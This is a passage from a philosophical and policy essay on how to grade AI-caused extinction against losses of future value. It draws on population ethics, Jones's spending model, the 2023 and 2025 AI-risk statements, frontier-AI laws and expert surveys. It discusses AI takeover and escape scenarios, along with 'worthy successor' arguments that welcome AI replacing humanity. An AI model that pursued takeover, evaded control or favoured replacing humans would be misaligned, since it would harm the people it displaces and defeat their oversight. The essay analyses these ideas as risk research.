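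A more troubling result is that removing the whole 20% risk of failing to survive scores the same as raising Flourishing, the value of an average surviving future as a share of the best one, from 10% to 12.5%. If failing to survive meant that everyone died, removing the risk would prevent 1.6 billion expected deaths among people alive now, while raising Flourishing need not save anybody.

A future in which AI kills everyone and flourishes counts as survival, because its value is far from zero, so the 20% isn't the chance that everyone dies. If such futures make up 15 of the 80 percentage points assigned to survival, and everyone also dies in the other 20, the chance that everyone dies is 35%. A person who read that humanity had an 80% chance of surviving would badly overestimate their own chance of surviving.

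### What else could make extinction bad

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons against extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She judges these by contractualism, on which an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected. She concludes that only the last two reasons count on this theory.

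Flourishing AI successors can make up for most of what a total view says extinction destroys, because new minds come into existence in enormous numbers and rational life continues. But they can't make up for anything a contractualist objects to, because the people who died are still dead. A contractualist and a totalist may therefore agree that ordinary extinction is terrible and disagree almost completely about this case.

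Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the claim that preventing future happy lives does not contribute to the wrongness of causing extinction. If they are right, preventing those lives is an additional wrong when humanity dies out without successors. It would count for less in this case, because happy AI lives would start instead, unless particular possible humans had a claim to exist that creating AIs could not satisfy.

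More happiness also doesn't guarantee more rational activity. Queen's University describes a paper in which Owen Clifton points out that a huge dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, so a theory that only adds up happiness can't explain why losing the utopia would be so much worse than losing the dystopia. Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains this better. Even if it does, the AI successors also reason, and may do so better than we do.

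Other accounts focus on projects that people have already begun. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our activities would lose their point if we did not expect humanity to continue. Someone who works on a cure for cancer, or teaches a child a dying language, expects other people to benefit from the work or carry it on. AI successors could continue some of these projects, such as proving our conjectures and performing Bach, but no people would be left to be cured of cancer or to speak the language.

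### Whether humanity has a value of its own

Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake), and sustaining it is the right response to that value. Valuing something in this way needn't mean wanting more of it. People can want the Great Sphinx to last without wanting a second one, and someone who accepts Frick's view can likewise care deeply about humanity's survival but very little about filling galaxies with people.

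Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, gives the sphinx example and replies that humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. She then asks what has to last. Frick says that humanity is special because of capacities such as language, rational thought, moral sensitivity and art. If humanity consists of those capacities, conscious machines could keep it going without any humans. Ord and Bostrom accept something close to this. Ord would include new kinds of moral agents in "humanity", and Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth.

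Finneron-Burns rejects that conclusion and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends if a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason or if flourishing machines replace us. She holds that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. The successors' future would then be worth 0 instead of 0.95.

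To explain why human bodies matter, she draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between the point of view of the cosmos and our own. It may make no difference to the cosmos who writes the music, but it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Kinship usually justifies giving your family extra weight, but few people think it justifies giving strangers none. It is therefore a good reason for people to want humanity to continue, but a weaker reason for saying that a universe full of happy minds is no better than an empty one, since those minds would have lives that matter to them.

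One of Frick's examples also makes the boundary less clear. He imagines human generations that each start from scratch, not knowing that earlier ones existed. He says that much of what we mean by humanity would then be lost, even though the species survives. AI successors that studied human history and continued human arts might preserve some of what those humans had lost.

On a middle position, humanity's survival has some value of its own, in addition to the value of good lives. Suppose it makes up 30% of the value of the best feasible future. The successors then get 0.95 for the remaining 70%, so their future is worth 0.665, a loss of about a third. But 30% is a very large claim on a linear view. If 20 billion galaxies supply the other 70%, humanity's survival would have to be worth as much as the good lives in more than 8 billion galaxies.

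The philosopher Fanciullo argues against adding a separate value for humanity, because it will inevitably conflict with other things that matter. In Finneron-Burns's example, people might have to cut consumption so severely to stop climate change that they suffered for the sake of the species. Frick can answer part of this, since he thinks we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not merely to keep it going in misery. His answer doesn't cover cases where humans and AI systems could both flourish but want the same resources. Anyone who values humanity separately needs to say how much AI wellbeing they would give up for it.

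### Welcoming successors, or keeping the future human

Some people would be glad to see AI take over. Dan Faggella, who writes about advanced AI, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should be happy for it to determine the future in humanity's place. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, according to Finneron-Burns, and argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than we do, we should engineer our own extinction so that the resources can go to them. This would not require killing anyone, because people could choose to have no more children.

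In answers to readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse contrasted Faggella's idea with a "humanity forever" view, in which great futures carry on our values and stay recognisably human. To someone with this view, a future run by AI successors could seem empty of everything people now care about, even if the successors thought hard about morality and did nothing cruel. Both camps want to avoid the obvious disasters from AI. Moorhouse thought they might disagree profoundly about what should come next, but might also be able to compromise.

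The universe is so large that, if value grows in proportion to resources, AI successors could leave humans the entire Milky Way and lose only one part in 20 billion of the value. Shiller's argument about resources is therefore much weaker if AI can settle other galaxies than if everyone has to share the Earth. A supporter of worthy successors has almost nothing to gain from humanity's death, and can condemn the killing while still wanting those successors to flourish.

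The same arithmetic also explains why the measure gives them so little reason to object. If leaving humans a galaxy gives up almost none of the future's value, then destroying that galaxy's worth of human life loses almost none of it either.

There is also a practical reason for caution, which is that nobody yet knows how to tell whether AI systems have experiences. Successors that only appeared to flourish could be worth nothing. If the chance that they were conscious was one half, the expected value of their future would fall from 0.95 to about 0.48. A mistaken handover could be permanent, but people who stay alive can investigate the question and still create successors later. On a linear view, even a thousand years of study would lose almost none of the future's value.

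MacAskill and Trammell also think some people should try to improve the futures in which humans lose control, by giving AI values that would still produce a good world if alignment failed. In the earlier example with four AI futures, raising the value of the takeover from 0.01 to 0.35 would gain 0.034, as much as making extinction impossible. Such work is sensible insurance as long as it doesn't make a takeover more likely or weaken efforts to prevent one. But it wouldn't reduce anyone's chance of being killed, and because the gains on the scale are equal, funders could overlook that.

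### Putting the deaths beside the grade

Defenders can reply that the measure was never meant to cover the deaths, so leaving them out isn't a flaw. MacAskill and Trammell divide an action's expected value into effects before and after 2100, and they model only the later effects. Killings this century belong to the earlier ones.

That reply works as long as everyone remembers what the model leaves out. It works less well when people use the result to choose careers or decide what to fund, because the omitted earlier part affects those choices too. MacAskill grants that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival, but he doesn't say how much weight to give them.

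The 80% and 10% figures show why the amount matters. Assume again that failing to survive means everyone dies. Let D be the extra weight of saving everyone now alive, in units where the best feasible future is worth 1 more than extinction. Removing the whole risk then gains

0.02 + 0.20 × D.

Any positive D makes this better than raising Flourishing to 12.5%. D has to be 0.1 to match raising Flourishing to 15%, which gains 0.04, and 3.5 to match perfecting the future. On a linear view, the total wellbeing of eight billion people gives a D of about 10^-29, so weights of 0.1 or 3.5 can't come from that total. They have to come from duties to particular people, such as a duty not to kill them or let others kill them, and these duties may not fit on the scale.

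A more modest remedy is to report expected deaths next to the grade. The government in the earlier example would then see an expected value of 0.33 with 400 million expected deaths for the slow plan, and 0.46 with 2 billion for the fast one. It would still have to decide how to weigh value against deaths, but it could see that the fast plan is not better on both. Reports should also give the chance that humanity ends separately from the chance that people are killed, since humanity could end through a peaceful handover in which nobody is killed.

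### Whether urgency needs the measure

The deaths alone may justify a great deal of effort. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

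In his model, people choose how much to consume now and how much to spend on reducing a single risk that everyone dies. If s is the share of income they should spend, then

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

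The full model gives larger numbers. Its main case assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which money could remove. It also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the simulations. All these results give future generations no weight. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the main result from 15.8% to 29.5%.

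The best amount to spend was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, spending nothing would be best if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the spending were only a fifth as effective. Nobody has good measurements of how much spending reduces the risk from AI, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The model still shows that someone can reject totalism, ignore the distant future and have strong reasons to spend far more on AI safety.

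The model's treatment of the successor case is also consistent with the moral clarity objection. The model counts only what the people alive now would lose, so the recommended 15.8% is the same whether the AI systems that kill everyone go on to flourish or feel nothing.

MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. They don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect fear of death to increase spending on survival as the dangers become clearer. Few people have a comparable personal reason to care how distant galaxies are used, so MacAskill and Trammell think extra effort on Flourishing may do more good than extra effort on survival. If they are right, people will treat extinction as urgent largely regardless of how the measure grades it.

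But concern for people alive now doesn't always favour caution. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI also reduced mortality, people might reasonably accept fairly large extinction risks in return for faster growth and longer lives. Someone who also counts future generations has a reason to refuse, and the graded measure can reflect that reason. The reason is much weaker, however, if good successors would follow.

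Jones's model also leaves out losses that kill nobody. It would justify no spending to prevent AI systems from taking all the galaxies and leaving people comfortable around one star, or to prevent a permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects alive and well fed. Deciding how much to spend on preventing those futures requires some judgement of how good they are.

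## The 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction and public debate

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about AI. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories besides the most famous ones. The statement does not mention value, potential or the long-run future, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about how to grade every future in the earlier cases.

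The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. A former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, kept the statement short because he thought that longer statements can bury their message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised that letter for lacking technical nuance about where to pause, but he signed the new statement, which did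 not call for a pause.

The statement also gave no reasons. A totalist could sign because of all the lives that would never begin, and someone with a person-affecting view could sign because eight billion people would die, without either having to persuade the other. The environmentalist Bill McKibben gave Meyer a reason that has little to do with theories of value. He had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and he hoped people might deal with one of these dangers in time.

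According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is also meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts take the worst risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a list of eminent signatories removes much of that fear, regardless of their views on ethics.

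Agreeing to these terms required little of the signatories, though. Meyer suspected that AI executives liked the sentence because it advertised the power of their technology without limiting what they could do with it. The linguist Emily Bender objected that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI. Three years later, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders complained in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

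### The sentence rewritten in terms of value

The Center could instead have asked people to sign this statement: "Reducing the share of the best feasible future's value that we expect to lose because of AI should be a global priority, alongside other causes of comparable expected loss."

To sign a statement about the share of future value lost, a reader would have to believe that outcomes can be ranked impartially and given numbers, which Crary denies. They would also need a theory of value, or a rule for combining several, because the share lost in the happy solar system case ranges from almost nothing to almost everything depending on the theory. They would have to measure losses against the best feasible future rather than the present, accept expected value even when tiny chances of vast goods dominate it, and decide whether conscious AI successors count. Each of these requirements would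 probably have reduced the number of signatures the Center collected.

Grading catastrophes by the share of future value lost would also weaken the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, and that civilisation fails to recover from one such war in a hundred. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value behind. Expected deaths are similar, at 100 million from nuclear war and 80 million from AI. But the expected loss of future value is 0.1% from nuclear war and 1% from AI, ten times as much. On a linear view, a pandemic that killed 100 million people and left the survivors to recover would barely count. A public health professor who was happy to sign a statement that listed AI alongside pandemics might not want to sign one that graded them this way.

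The rewritten sentence could also change what governments do. In the earlier example with four AI futures, most of the expected loss came from the comfortable one, so a government that took the rewritten sentence literally might decide that its main job was to improve a world whose people had no complaints.

The rewrite also covers outcomes other than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive or the settlement in which humans keep one star. If a government proposed to cut the risk of extinction by giving one ruler control of all advanced AI, nothing in the 2023 sentence would count against the plan.

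### From one danger to one ban

The next big campaign, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, took nearly the opposite approach. Its signatories want a specific policy, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. But they can support it for any of the many reasons listed in the preamble, which include economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedom and dignity, threats to national security, and possibly extinction.

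At least 71,390 people have signed the open letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. So very different people can unite around a remedy as well as around extinction, if each of them fears at least one of the things the remedy is meant to prevent. Nobody has to say how much worse one of those things is than another.

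Extinction returned to public debate in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. This was a personal estimate, and Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence.

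Readers can understand that estimate without a theory of value. With eight billion people alive, it means more than 800 million expected deaths. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took it as close to a threat. The British politician Darren Jones cited it in a letter calling for a new international treaty on AI.

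The phrase "an expected loss of ten points on the value scale" probably would not have had the same effect. But factors other than the wording also contributed. A resignation had started the story, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling its shares to the public.

### What people mean by "doom"

Public statements soon became less specific. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which also covers outcomes other than extinction. Axios listed Hubinger's figure alongside others from well-known people. Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These may not be estimates of the same event, and Amodei's could be higher only because it covers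 more outcomes.

"Doom" is an even broader term, which Axios calls a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, including terrorists with AI-designed weapons and systems that escape human control. A commenter on LessWrong wanted to replace it with at least four outcomes, by asking separately whether humans die out and whether the future contains much of value. Another pointed out that "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for someone's estimate, can mean either the chance that a bad outcome happens or the chance that it is already inevitable. If there is a 30% chance that nothing can save us, and a 50% chance of disaster otherwise, the chance of a bad outcome is 65%. Someone could still reasonably answer 30%, and only the other 35 percentage points are worth trying to reduce.

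Surveys of experts also often merge the outcomes. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%, but neither figure shows how much of the risk was extinction.

Critics are right that the graded measure blurs what is plain about extinction, but the existing debate isn't clear either. Under the graded measure, people at least have to say how bad they think disempowerment is.

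### What the bills and laws count

A ban on causing human extinction couldn't be enforced after the fact, so legislators have to define something that comes earlier. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, defines superintelligence by its capabilities, and the summary doesn't mention extinction. Under the bill, a system is superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

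*Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) describes Sanders's political strategy as built on human survival, with warnings of extinction from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His speech on 2 December did not change any law. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that his bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and that he plans to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers.

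The graded measure captures one difference between this bill and the 2025 statement that a count of extinction risk would miss. The bill's ban is permanent, while the statement's ends once scientists and the public are satisfied. If people can't reach other galaxies without superintelligence, a ban that lasted forever would lose nearly all future value on a linear view, and Bostrom would class it as permanent stagnation. A temporary ban would lose almost nothing. In practice the difference is smaller, because Congress could repeal the bill's ban.

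California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, measures catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage. According to the California State Assembly analysis, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations.

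The model must also do something specific in that incident, such as give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. The Assembly's wording requires both the harm and the behaviour, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists these behaviours as alternatives to the deaths and the damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the law excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

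The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That autumn, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the act was also narrower because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

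This table applies three of these tests and the graded measure to four outcomes.

| Outcome | SB 53's harm threshold | Extinction, as in the 2023 sentence | Disempowerment, as in the ban bill | Share forgone on a linear view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI cyberattack kills 60 people | Met | No | No | Almost 0% |
| AI kills everyone and nothing valuable follows | Met | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| AI kills everyone and flourishing AI fills the universe | Met | Yes | Yes | 5% |
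| People keep the solar system and unfeeling AI takes the rest | Not met if nobody is hurt and no property lost | No | Yes | Almost 100% |

California's law uses its threshold to decide when companies have duties, and a low threshold makes sense for that purpose, although putting 60 deaths in the same category as eight billion would be absurd in a scale of badness. Regulators can learn from small disasters, and a company that has to prevent an attack on 60 people will probably have to take some of the precautions that would prevent a much larger one. A court can also count deaths and dollars without having to decide whether hedonism is true, which evidence in court can't settle.

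Counting deaths fails in the last row. Only the ban bill and the graded measure treat the peaceful takeover as a disaster, and the bill does so without a theory of value, because its sponsors named disempowerment as something to prevent.

### How the public and researchers judge extinction

Most people don't seem to share the judgement that makes extinction special to longtermists. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments with a total of 2,507 British students and members of the British and American public. They adapted Parfit's comparison, asking people to consider no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the three in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

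Parfit thought the second difference was greater. Only 23% of the British public agreed. Other participants saw altered versions of the question:

| Version | Share who thought the last step to extinction was the greater difference |
|---|---|
| Humans die | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% |
| The text spells out the long-term consequences | 50% |
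| Humanity would otherwise go on to a utopia | 77% |

The majority in the first row judged sensibly if they were counting deaths. With eight billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion. When the scenarios involved sterilization instead of killing, twice as many participants saw extinction as the bigger difference.

This helps to explain how the 2023 sentence could work on a public that doesn't hold longtermist views. People hear "extinction" and think of everyone dying, which is bad enough without considering the lost future. However, the utopia result suggests that most people will give weight to the quality of a lost future once somebody describes it to them, so the graded measure may be closer to ordinary thinking than its critics suppose. But the experiments weren't about AI, and they didn't cover futures in which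 people survive without power. They also don't show which message would make anyone support a policy, because people can judge one outcome to be much worse than another without wanting to pay to prevent it.

Opinion polls are less precise. The Center for AI Safety cited a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports a Politico poll in which about two in three respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The polls asked different questions, so they provide little evidence about whether opinion has changed. A person who agrees that AI could "destroy humanity" might also be thinking of either mass death or a world run by machines.

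In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers something closer to a graded question. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences, and asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms humans at every task: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

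These answers are useful because they record hopes and fears separately, which a single probability of doom can't do. But they don't give the share of value lost, because nobody said what the middle grades were worth. An invented respondent might divide the total 20, 30, 20, 20 and 10, from best to worst. If the grades are worth 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the expected loss is 59%. If outcomes below the top grade are worth very little, and the values are 0.9, 0.01, 0.001, 0 and 0, the same answers imply a loss of about 82%. A totalist and a critic of totalism could each assign their own values to the grades, which neither could do if the researchers had reported only an expected loss.

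### What rival states could agree on

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended maxipok on political grounds in reply to MacAskill and Assadi's case against it. The commenter argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, since such an agreement doesn't seem to commit them to any particular future. They would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for choosing them. The commenter feared that abandoning maxipok would lead towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps that one actor takes alone to settle the outcome.

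A small example shows why this is plausible. Two rival states each value a future built on their own ideals at 0.6, one built on the other's at 0.1, and extinction at 0. The chance of extinction is 20%, and if humanity survives, each state is equally likely to prevail. Both therefore put the expected value of the future at 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28. A treaty that halves the risk of extinction raises this to 0.315, so both can sign. A treaty that guarantees the first state's ideals if humanity survives gives the first state 0.48 and the second 0.08, so the second will refuse.

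But the states have other options. Suppose they can divide the resources and each promise to avoid what the other finds most abhorrent. If each values the resulting future at 0.45, the deal is worth 0.36 to each, more than the treaty on extinction. Each can judge the deal by its own grades, so they don't need to agree on a theory of value. Two states that negotiated only about extinction would never look for such a deal. They would still have to trust each other to keep it for a very long time. That is a serious difficulty, but it also applies to promises not to build dangerous AI.

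In 2023 Hendrycks cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, which supports the commenter, since Cold War rivals with opposite ideals limited their arsenals. AI is a harder case because the systems that might kill everyone could also determine who holds power in the future. States can agree that they want to avoid extinction and still find that every way of preventing it favours somebody's future. A pause helps whoever is behind, and an inspector who checks for dangerous training may also see a rival's secrets. Strong World Government is the extreme example, a plan that removes a risk of extinction by settling who rules.

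The coordination argument is therefore a good reason to put extinction first in a treaty or a public appeal. It doesn't show that extinction is the only loss worth negotiating about, and it doesn't affect which losses a foundation or research group should count when deciding privately what to fund.

### Descriptive and evaluative definitions

Whether the public and analysts should use different measures is partly a question about definitions. Greaves distinguishes purely descriptive definitions, which use no evaluative concepts, from evaluative ones. "Everyone dies" is descriptive, as are California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The loss of most of the future's expected value is an evaluative definition because applying it requires deciding what is good.

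Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. Scientists often avoid evaluative language, so they might discuss the subject more readily without it. When people disagree about value, they still agree on which events meet a descriptive definition, and argue about how bad those events are. If the definition is evaluative, they argue about which events qualify, though they agree that any that do are terrible. The happy solar system scenario caused this kind of argument on LessWrong, where Nesov and the critics knew exactly what they were imagining but couldn't agree on what to call it.

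Greaves doesn't think either kind of disagreement is clearly better for discussion. That seems right for philosophers, who have time to find out what they disagree about, but less so for a treaty or a law. Two governments that sign a promise to prevent extinction can keep it even if they disagree about why extinction matters. If they instead promise to prevent large losses of value, each may later accuse the other of breaking the promise by building the society it always wanted.

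Even "extinction" needs a careful definition. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually, so the catastrophe must be premature extinction, and that ordinary evolution into a new species would not be a concern. The best definition Greaves finds is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". By that definition, AI that kills every human and flourishes has not caused an extinction, though hardly anyone who read the 2023 sentence would have understood it that way.

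Greaves also describes a way to connect the two kinds of definition, in which analysts use an evaluative idea to find the events that matter most and then describe those events in neutral terms that other people can study. A government could ask its advisers for separate probabilities that AI kills everyone, that a dictatorship becomes permanent, and that humans permanently lose control of their future. A totalist and a contractualist would weigh these outcomes very differently, but both could use the probabilities, and voters could understand them without learning what a best feasible future is.

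Someone still has to choose which events to list. Greaves warns that this choice relies on the chooser's own beliefs about what is valuable and what is likely, and that describing events more precisely usually means leaving some out. A flaw that nobody notices in common-sense utopia is harder to name than a permanent dictatorship, so it would appear in no treaty or opinion poll. Only people already asking how good the future could be would have reason to look for it.
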